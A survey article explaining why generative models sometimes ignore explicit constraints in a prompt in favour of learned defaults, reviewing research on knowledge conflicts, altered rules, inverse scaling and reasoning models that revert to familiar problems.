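# When Learned Priors Override Explicit Constraints in Generative Models

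## Priors, constraints and how one overrides the other

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code, images or three-dimensional shapes after training on a large collection of existing ones. In training, it learns which features usually occur together, and most of the time these learned patterns make its output good. They cause problems when a user explicitly asks for something unusual and the model produces the usual thing anyway.

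When a two-line prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, some language models answer London and others answer Warsaw. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tried 47,299 prompts of this kind on 31 openly available models. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time.

Code assistants run into the same problem when a software library changes. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, a function added to the Python library NumPy in June 2024. GPT-4o mini is a small OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023. When asked for example code, it called the older function `np.unique` and used the new function's name as a variable name.

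In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked ten image models to draw a person wading in a swimming pool whose water has infinitely strong surface tension. Nobody could sink into such water, so the person should be on top of it. Most of the models drew ordinary wading well, but most failed under the altered rule, and some drew the person sinking in as usual.

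A model's *prior* is what training leads it to expect before it takes the user's specification into account. A *constraint* is a checkable requirement that comes with the request, such as a fact, a function signature, a box position or an object count. The *default* is the output the model gives when the constraint is absent, such as Warsaw, `np.unique` or a person standing in the water. An *override* is a failure in which the model violates a constraint it received and returns the default or something close to it. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, they attributed one group of winning entries to a "strong prior". In their explanation, a model has two sources of information, the text it learned from in training and the text of the prompt, and the two can disagree.

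### How the models produce an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network reads the tokens so far and computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, in the form that *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) gives for transformers, the usual architecture:

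p(next token = v) = exp(s_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(s_u / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, usually 1, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the weights to give a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. That is why the model already scores "Warsaw" highly after "the capital of Poland is" before anyone uses it.

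Attention is the part of the network that carries information between positions in the text. Each position produces a list of numbers, its query q, which is compared with a key k from every position it can access. The weight on position i is exp(q·k_i / √d), where d is the length of q and of each key, divided by the sum of the same expression over all those positions. The network then uses these weights to average the information stored at the positions. This is how "London" in the first line of a prompt can affect the answer in the last. However, attention only makes the constraint available, and later layers may use it a lot or very little.

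Diffusion models, which produce many of today's images, start from noise instead of text. In training, a program adds random noise to real images and the network learns to estimate the clean image underneath. To generate, the sampler begins with pure noise, asks the network for its estimate of the clean image, moves part of the way towards it and repeats as the noise level falls. This stepwise process is denoising. In the notation of Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models*, the direction of each step comes from

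(D(x_t, t) − x_t) / σ(t)²

where x_t is the current noisy image, D the network's clean estimate and σ the noise level. The ideal D is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. Early on, almost any image could, so the average mostly reflects what is common in the training data, and the prior has its say before there is any picture to speak of.

Conditioning either kind of model on an input means making its output probabilities depend on that input. For a language model, the constraint is just more tokens in the prompt. In a typical text-to-image model, an encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and attention lets the model use them in generating each region of the image. A sampling rule called guidance can strengthen the prompt's effect. Neither procedure checks the finished output against the constraint. How strongly the output responds to the constraint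 depends on what the network learned in training.

### Weighing the constraint against the prior

A compact way to describe the competition is

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) · p(c | x, y)^w

where y is a possible output, x the request, c the constraint and w the weight the constraint receives. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": compute the right-hand side for every output, then rescale so that the results sum to one. The term p(y | x) is the prior. The term p(c | x, y) measures how well output y fits the constraint. With w = 1 the expression is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. With w = 0 the constraint has no effect at all.

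Suppose only two outputs are possible, the default and the required one. The prior favours the default 99 to 1, and the model treats the constraint as 20 to 1 evidence against the default. With w = 1, the odds on the default are 99/20, or 4.95 to 1, and it appears about 83% of the time. With w = 2, the evidence counts twice, so the odds fall to 99/400 and the default appears about 20% of the time. The two outputs are equally likely at w ≈ 1.53, and at w = 3 the default appears about 1.2% of the time. A model can therefore shift the odds by a factor of twenty in response to a constraint and still violate it most of the time.

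Ordinary sampling makes a violation less likely without ruling it out. At w = 2, a user who makes ten independent requests has about an 89% chance of meeting the default at least once. Greedy decoding hides the odds instead: in this two-way choice it returns the default every time at w = 1 and never at w = 2. Lowering the temperature does something similar by degrees. At τ = 0.5 the odds are squared, so the 83% becomes 96% and the 20% becomes about 6%. Temperature exaggerates whichever output already leads, whereas w can change which one leads. (Some decoding rules, contrastive decoding among them, try to raise w directly.)

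Liang and colleagues use a similar formula to keep simulated cars on the road. They multiply the model's probability for a sample by exp(−γℓ), where ℓ is a penalty that equals zero only when the sample satisfies the constraint. The factor γ has the same role as w. As γ grows without limit, the probability of every invalid sample approaches zero, and the prior determines only the relative probabilities of the valid ones. The constraint is hard in that limit, but a prompt alone does not impose a hard constraint.

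This account describes how models behave, not what networks compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a reason to expect a resemblance between the two. It argues that if pretraining draws on many tasks, the best possible predictor updates on its context in a Bayesian way, and a well-trained model approximates that predictor without explicitly running Bayes' rule at test time. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), good average prediction does not establish that a model computes Bayesian updates. It also cites work from 2024 that derived a condition any Bayesian predictor must meet in certain settings and found that language models violate it. The number w is best read as a summary fitted after the fact, and it may change when the wording changes.

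The description is still useful. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models learning from examples in a prompt with the same kind of odds, one term for the prior and one for the evidence. The description also gives a simple prediction to test. A cipher fixes its own solution, so a program that ruled out every wrong solution would decode likely and unlikely messages equally well. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would not, because next-token training favours probable text even where probability ought to be irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts results in which GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained for reasoning, did much better but showed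 the same pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. These figures show that the prior matters, but not that each wrong answer was a more probable sentence than the correct one, which an override would require.

"The prior" also covers more than one quantity. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how strongly word frequency influences a model's predictions and finds that this influence falls as the context carries more information and tends to be weaker in larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues, however, find that larger models are more likely to give the memorised answer instead of the one in the prompt. The two results are compatible because a larger model can make better use of the surrounding text, and so rely less on word frequency, while also storing facts more firmly.

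### Telling an override from other failures

A model may produce a wrong output because it lacks the skill, the instruction has two readings, or the constraint never reached the network. Calling the failure an override therefore requires evidence that the model succeeds on a matched usual case, that it can produce the required output when no strong default competes, that it received the constraint, and that its errors match the default.

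A matched control keeps the task the same but removes the conflict between the prior and the constraint. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty shootout in text and asks who won, once under normal scoring and once under altered rules, such as a point for every miss. Both versions require the same counting. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, scored 100%. The other models scored around 90% and were more sensitive to the rule changes. Lei and colleagues pair each altered scene with an ordinary version and set the altered score to zero if the ordinary picture scores below 0.5 out of 1. This guards against lucky successes, but it also means that some of the drop they report comes from an inability to draw even the ordinary scene. A study of overrides alone would do better to leave those scenes out.

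A model that succeeds on the usual case may still be unable to produce the unusual output under any conditions. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a scientist in terms that fit two people, add a fact that rules one of them out, and ask which is meant. To check whether the models know the relevant facts, they also ask about those facts in isolation. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models picked the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, and many of the errors came from models that got the isolated facts right. The paper's theory of these errors is narrow because it assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates (the w = 0 case of the formula above). This assumption largely guarantees that the more frequent association wins.

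Another approach is to keep the format the same and weaken the learned default. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave three small Llama 3 models prompts that contradicted what they had learned about world capitals and Olympic medal winners. The models mostly stuck to memory on capitals and mostly followed the prompt on medal winners, which presumably appear far less often in training data. The models could therefore adopt a contradicting statement, so a general inability to do so doesn't explain their answers on capitals.

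A model may violate a constraint because it never received it. Long prompts get cut off, and retrieval systems fetch the wrong page. Partial information has the same effect. When Ashik and colleagues gave eleven models only a short description of a library change, 43% of the programs that attempted the change ran. Adding the full documentation raised that to 66%. Some of the original failures therefore came from missing input, since a model cannot follow a parameter list it has never seen.

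The last requirement concerns which wrong answers the model gives, and checking it requires knowing the model's default answer. Bae and colleagues find the default by asking the question with no context. They then add a contradicting context and sort the replies into those that match the original answer, those that match the context, and the rest. Without the no-context step, a model that has no default can appear to be following the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never gave a book's memorised author when the prompt named a different one, but these models had no default to fall back on, since they scored 0% on naming authors when the prompt contained no conflict.

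An invented example combines the tests. A user tells a recipe assistant that defaults to Celsius to give oven temperatures in kelvin. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for "an absolute scale", which could also mean the Rankine scale, and a hasty reader might take it to mean exact figures. Each entry is a count out of 100 attempts.

| Test | Override | Lack of skill | Ambiguity | Unread input |
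|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe, correct in Celsius | 98 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Bare conversion to kelvin, correct | 97 | 31 | 96 | 97 |
| Repeats the instruction when asked | 99 | 98 | 99 | 0 |
| Recipe with instruction: correct in kelvin | 35 | 29 | 48 | 0 |
| Recipe with instruction: Celsius | 62 | 5 | 34 | 98 |
| Recipe with instruction: anything else | 3 | 66 | 18 | 2 |
| Correct in kelvin after a clearer instruction | 37 | 30 | 95 | 0 |

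If the model can't convert to kelvin, it gives various wrong kelvin figures and also fails when asked only to do the conversion. If the instruction is ambiguous, the answers split between its possible readings, and rewriting it mostly solves the problem. A missing instruction is the easiest cause to confuse with an override, because the model gives its default answer in both cases. Some correct answers in kelvin point to an override, since a model that never received the instruction has no reason to use kelvin. But if the default is strong enough, the model will give no kelvin answers even when it has received the instruction. Asking the model to repeat the instruction is a more direct way to check whether it received one.

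Real failures are rarely this clear-cut. The NumPy case comes close. The documentation was in the prompt, the error was to use a familiar older function, and with documentation GPT-4o mini made at least some use of the new function in 96 of the study's 97 cases of newly added functions. The swimming pool case is less clear. Lei and colleagues also tested ten image models on simplified symbolic scenes, and the models scored between 0.19 and 0.61 out of 1 even under ordinary rules, so weak rule-following probably explains part of what looks like a learned prior for normal water.

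It is debatable whether "Warsaw" is a failure in the Poland example. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that people also want models to resist false statements planted in a prompt, and the test doesn't specify which behaviour is wanted. The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the memorised capital 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format and 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" the country "is". "Of course" may lower the weight on the constraint, or it may be a fair hint that the user wants the well-known answer. "Warsaw" counts as an override only if the user has made clear that the model should follow the statement in the prompt.

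## Answers that contradict facts in the prompt

The Poland question creates a knowledge conflict, in which a fact in the prompt (an in-context fact) contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights during training. To create such conflicts, researchers usually take a question with a known answer, substitute another answer of the same kind, and put the altered statement before the question. A reply of Warsaw counts as memorised, and a reply of London counts as in-context.

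Fouilhé and colleagues let each model write up to ten tokens and searched them for either city. As a check, they also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two cities and counted the more probable city as its answer. The two methods agreed closely on how often models gave the memorised answer (a correlation of 0.98) but less well on in-context answers (0.73), mainly because a model that writes freely sometimes names a third city.

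### Altered sentences and coherent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built the substitution test for systems that answer questions from a passage. In one example, they changed a passage on the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the US fought, the model still answered Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and summarised the results with a memorisation ratio:

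M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. If 20 of a model's 100 replies gave the original answer, 50 gave the substitute and 30 gave something else, the ratio would be 20/70, or about 0.29. The ratio excludes the 30 other replies, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the model read the passage well.

The main model was T5, a Google language model, further trained on one of two question sets. It reverted to the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on Natural Questions and up to 75% when trained on NewsQA, which is based on news articles. The rate also rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. However, the model reverted most often on questions it had been trained on with their original answers, or on similar ones, and general-purpose chatbots have usually not had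 this training.

These results also call for caution because swapping one name can make a passage contradict itself. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The monument and the country both still point to the original answer, so it may be reasonable for a model to discount the sentence.

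To remove these clues, they had ChatGPT write a whole passage supporting each false answer. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a government website, a royal palace and museums. A separate classifier checked that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after being given its own account of the facts, since its first answer was evidently not firm.

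When the coherent passage was the only evidence, the models readily gave the false answer. The same models had mostly not done so with the bare substitutions, so the use of newer models can't fully explain the difference from Longpre's results. When the prompt also contained a passage that agreed with the memorised answer, the models tended to give that answer instead. A system that retrieves several documents could easily put both kinds of passage in the prompt.

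Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, instead reduced the test to the two-line capitals prompt. They tested small open models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary, models gave the memorised capital more often when either the country or the false capital was common in the training text. Such a simple prompt makes it easy to change one thing at a time, but the findings may not hold for other models, facts and wordings.

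### The capitals test on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues studied that question in models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Their prompts about capitals pair 218 countries with the capitals of other countries, and they added five more kinds of fact. The correlation in the table compares the models' ranking by size with their ranking by how many memorised answers they gave, so +1 would mean that every larger model gave more memorised answers.

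| Kind of fact | Prompts | Memorised answers, average | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| All six pooled | | 24% | +0.53 |

The size trend partly reflects how many facts the models know. Without any conflict in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%, while the best Ministral-3 base model reached 78%. The correlation is strongest for book authors and company founders, where small models often have no memorised answer to revert to. It is weakest for capitals and official languages, where models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recall 85% or more. The pooled correlation of +0.53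 therefore probably overstates how much size affects a model's choice between two available answers.

Knowledge is only part of the explanation, though. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested each model only on facts it had first answered correctly. Each test put a false claim before two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false answer. A model counted as following the claim only if both replies agreed with it. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models still followed false claims less often. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the rate stayed high at most sizes. The capitals test shows a similar split. The correlation with size is +0.82 within Pythia but only +0.14 within post-trained Qwen3.

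The effect of frequency also varies between models. Fouilhé's team used word counts from web pages, Wikipedia and news to estimate how common each country is in text. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital for 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75% of those about the most common tenth. A clear rise of this kind appears in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B hardly ever gave a memorised capital in this format, so there was little room for a rise, but its base version gave one 21% to 32% of the time and shows no rise either. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens of training text may have been enough for it to memorise even rare countries' capitals strongly, or the word counts may poorly reflect how common each country is in that text.

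Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, does not consistently raise or lower the share of memorised answers. On questions about capitals, it lowered the share by an average of 10 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 41 in Ministral-3 Instruct. In Ministral-3 Reasoning, the share fell by 14 points. The test gave every model plain text without the usual chat formatting and limited its output to ten tokens. This kept the comparison even, but it left reasoning models no room to reason, and the chat models were not run the way people normally use them.

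The wording of the prompt often mattered more than the choice of model. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the rate of in-context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. This supports Xie's result on a much wider set of models. Because the passage was also longer than the sentence, the researchers tested the effect of length by placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In other families, it raised the rate in some models but lowered it in others, including Qwen3-4B (by 28 points) and the smallest Ministral-3 base model (by 39). Length alone therefore can't explain why coherent passages consistently raised the rate.

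When the false statement came after the biology text, right next to the question, Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital only 41% of the time. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models simply favoured recent text. Stating the falsehood twice in a row raised the rate of in-context answers to between 85% and 97% for every Pythia model.

One variant changes "is London" to "is not London", which should remove any preference for London in a model that understands the sentence. Pythia-12B's preference for the named city fell from 51% to 9%, but Pythia-160M's went from 96% to 97%. The smallest model was evidently repeating the city in the prompt regardless of the negation. An answer that matches the prompt therefore doesn't always show that a model has understood the stated fact, and small models sometimes appear to follow the prompt when they are only copying from it.

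The paper gives two figures for the effect of the question's phrasing. The abstract gives up to 80 points without specifying the comparison. That figure matches an appendix test on Pythia alone, in which phrasing changed the rate of in-context answers by at least 80 points. The body gives 95 points, which is the result for Qwen3-14B with "Of course" in a test of five phrasings on all 31 models. In that test, the rate for GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points.

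The researchers also looked for where in the network the scores of the two answers diverge. They used the logit lens, which runs an intermediate layer's output through the final step that normally produces token scores. With 500 prompts per condition, they compared the two cities' scores at every layer. In all four families, a decisive gap appeared only in the second half of the network. This shows where the preference becomes readable, but earlier layers may already have done the computation that leads to it.

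### Longer prompts

In ordinary use, the relevant fact may be one sentence in a hundred pages. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each on 300 questions that the model answered consistently from memory. They supplied a passage that either agreed with or contradicted the memorised answer, surrounded by growing amounts of irrelevant text. The models did worse with the contradicting passages. As the text got longer, the difference grew, up to 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and the models gave memorised answers more often.

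They conclude that models rely more on stored knowledge as prompts get longer. That fairly describes the output, but the cause could be that models fail to find the passage. A model that misses a passage answers from memory, which can still be right if the passage agrees with its memory but is wrong if the passage contradicts it. The gap between the two cases would then grow with prompt length even if the model gave every fact it found the same weight as before. The output would therefore look the same for unread input and an override, to use the terms from the kelvin example.

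Position matters as well as length. *Lost-In-The-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues) measured how much of each open-ended answer came from the supplied text, in English, Spanish and Danish. The figure was around 50% to 76%, even when the text agreed with what the models knew. Models tended to overlook information that came late in the text, and reasoning models used the text less than other models did.

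### How far the findings carry over to newer models

The large commercial models of 2026 keep to their learned answers less often than the size trend would predict. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions about topics such as film directors and book authors. In one condition, a single false sentence preceded the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then received the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of false answers for the best-known third of the subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

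| Model | False sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 27.3 |

The last column covers only 33 questions per model, so 3% is one answer. Across all levels of popularity, the models could answer between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly without a document, and it is reasonable for a model to accept a document on a topic it has no information about. The middle column also combines two changes, since the model has already given an answer and the prompt explicitly mentions a disagreement.

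Still, the differences are large. When the models were given only the false sentence, the subject's popularity made little difference except in Llama 4 Maverick. After the models had answered from memory, all except Gemini became clearly more resistant on well-known subjects. This looks like Yu's frequency effect, but it appears only when something in the conversation brings up the stored answer. When told to answer only from the document, the models adopted the false answer essentially every time.

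*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions on health, economics and psychology. It kept only questions that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. A language model then wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. The five models chose the document's answer in most cases, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they followed it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer most often. On FaithEval, an older set of openly counterfactual passages, models mostly kept their own answer.

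Commercial models, like the small ones, are influenced by coherent evidence and sensitive to instructions and wording. The correlation between size and memorised answers does not extend to them in any simple way. They have also had far more training in following instructions than Pythia or GPT-2, and researchers test them through a chat interface, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. In these newer models, the more common failure on simple facts seems to be relying too much on the prompt.

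### When the model should reject the prompt

The Poland prompt doesn't make clear which answer the user wants. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task. Models had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, combine the passage with memory, or report on two passages that disagreed. The passage agreed with the model's own answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model's answer is that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a passage attributing them to Mars's gravity would contradict it plausibly, and one attributing them to a dance party would do so implausibly.

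The tests covered GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Conflict between the passage and a model's memory had little effect on copying. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with a passage that implausibly contradicted its memory than with one that matched it, and Qwen2.5-14B scored about 46 points lower. These drops fit the familiar pattern of memory interfering with a task that should not depend on it.

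Conflict also hurt performance on the opposite task, in which the model was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with the learned answer, 33.7% when it contradicted that answer plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. This is the reverse of an override, because the model violated its instruction by following the passage instead of giving the learned answer.

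The memory task counts an answer as correct if it matches the one the model endorsed beforehand, but the questions come from sets where more than one answer is defensible. One question is about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, where one source passage supports fishing and another supports IT, medicine and trading. A model that switches answers has disobeyed the instruction, but its new answer isn't necessarily wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse on this task than GPT-5.5 did under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test. That test used one bare sentence about a fact with a settled answer, and warned that the sentence might be false.

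Sun and colleagues also tried to make the plausible passages more persuasive by adding an explanation. For Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy on the passage-only task from 28.5% to 42.2% and lowered it on the memory-only task from 18.4% to 6.4%. In the formula with the weight w, giving more weight to everything in the prompt helps only if the answer should rely on all of it.

Whether a model should accept a prompt's false claims depends on its task. In one example, a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question is whether one can treat a toothache without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer is yes. One model repeated the passage's advice, including the claim that home treatment works. GPT-4o, acting as a grader, marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous. It should have compared the reply with the reference answer, as instructed,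 though it would have been right to reject the passage if it had been advising someone with toothache.

How a person phrases a claim is another clue to whether they want the model to adopt it. Du and colleagues compared 19 ways of stating a falsehood. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive. Models were less likely to adopt a claim that someone's brother believed, or one that "might" be true. Some of this variation is sensible, since a brother's opinion is weak evidence and an invitation to suppose something is a request to go along with it. But models also adopted claims more often when they were phrased in the tone people use with children, which has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

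A model cannot always tell an error from an update. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the football World Cup, which Argentina held until Spain won the 2026 final. If a model was trained before that match, a prompt that names Spain as champion contradicts what it learned, just as a prompt that puts Poland's capital in London does. Models seem hardest to correct on changeable facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact is changeable or disputed predicts resistance to the prompt better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for how often editors revised an item's entry in Wikidata, a public database, but those questions mostly concerned stable facts.

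When the user's wishes are unclear, a model can point out the conflict instead of silently choosing a side. Luo and colleagues found that the models did this in only about a third of the multiple-choice replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. The researchers also embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually completed the task and corrected the false claim more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse when the stakes were high. All five models flagged fewer conflicts as the documents became more plausible. Overall, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, whose errors a reader is most likely to miss.

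## Redefined rules and altered puzzles

A model may have good reason to reject a factual claim in the prompt, because the claim could be false, but that reason doesn't apply to a rule the user makes up. If a user lets π equal 462 for the next question, the model only has to apply the new value.

### Three tasks on which larger models did worse

Three winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling contest test whether models apply such rules. In Memo Trap, the model must write a famous quotation with a different last word. In Redefine, it must answer a simple question that depends on a new meaning given to a familiar symbol or word. In Resisting Correction, it must repeat a sentence exactly, even if the sentence contains a spelling mistake. McKenzie and colleagues had people answer at least 50 items from each task, and every answer matched the intended one.

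In one Memo Trap item, the model must complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". The test compares only the probabilities of "heavy" and "fonder". If a model assigns 2% to "heavy" and 60% to "fonder", the correct ending's share is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.60), or about 3%, and the model gets the item wrong. Random guessing between the two endings would be right 50% of the time.

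In most model families, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily as model size increased. GPT-4 scored below 50%, and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the unusual word, while larger ones corrected it more often. Two families with extra training on human preferences showed a stronger decline, although that training was meant to help them follow instructions better.

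Small models may score higher partly because they tend to copy recent text, as the smallest Pythia model does. The prompts contain the right answers, "heavy" and "462", but not the wrong ones, "fonder" and "3.14", so a model that does this would pick the right answer without applying the rule. The declining scores still suggest that learned expectations grow stronger as models get larger.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar preference in Python. Its prompt swaps the names of `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays a value. Code to print the length of x should then read `len(print(x))`, but large models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`.

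### Larger models, demonstrations and longer reasoning

Some of the downward trends reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. On six tasks, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy fell with model size and then rose again, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Accuracy on Redefine kept falling.

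A U-shaped trend can still end at a poor score. On Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model scored only slightly higher than the next largest and stayed below 50%. On Resisting Correction, the largest model did no better than the smallest.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier, distracting task, such as completing the famous quotation. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and large models can ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

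Adding one solved example to the prompt helped the largest model on all four tasks where performance had kept falling as models grew, and it flattened the trend on Redefine. In one Redefine item, the user says to treat "998+109" as text and asks for its first digit. The answer is 9, although the sum, 1107, starts with 1. A solved example like this shows that the user means the instruction literally. But on Memo Trap and Redefine, the largest model with one example still did worse than the smallest, or not much better. When the example also included written-out reasoning, models with at least 8 billion parameters improved on Memo Trap, but only the largest model improved on Redefine, by about 6 points.

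Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and varied how long the models reasoned. On Resisting Correction, all three improved with longer reasoning. On Memo Trap, the OpenAI models improved, while Claude did worse with reasoning turned on but stayed steady as the reasoning got longer. On Redefine, Claude improved and the OpenAI models changed little. These are 2025 models, so the results don't establish that any of the three tasks is difficult for current ones.

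The researchers wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse when the researchers had them reason for longer. They often began by naming the paradox and then tried its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant mathematical statements tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. The extra text would not make the question itself easier, but it may have made the paradox harder to recognise.

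### Reasoning that returns to the familiar problem

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 164 altered problems. To produce the 84 mathematics items, GPT-4o mini proposed five variants of each of 220 competition problems, 90 from the American exam AIME and 130 from the MATH500 collection. A second model, o4-mini, filtered the 1,100 variants, and a person with mathematical training checked those that remained. The other 80 items alter ten well-known logic puzzles so that the answer becomes trivial. In one example, twelve coins are all identical, and the question is which one is heavier.

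One puzzle alters the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model considered this reading, dismissed it as trivial, changed "permanently" to "temporarily" and computed the Fibonacci numbers. A check that only tested whether the model had read the condition would miss this failure.

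To separate reading the puzzle from solving it, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the first 15 paragraphs of each response and asked whether any part resembled the correct solution. The table shows the puzzle results as percentages. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models. Each of the other rows compares one model with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Condition recognised, off | Condition recognised, on |
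|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 80.0 | 97.3 |

With reasoning on, about 59% of Qwen3-32B responses recognised the condition but still ended in a wrong answer. Lack of skill is an unlikely cause, because the altered puzzles are easier than the originals and the same model solved many more of them with reasoning off. However, the check for recognition was lenient. It required only one paragraph resembling one correct step, so a model could pass by mentioning the literal reading and then rejecting it.

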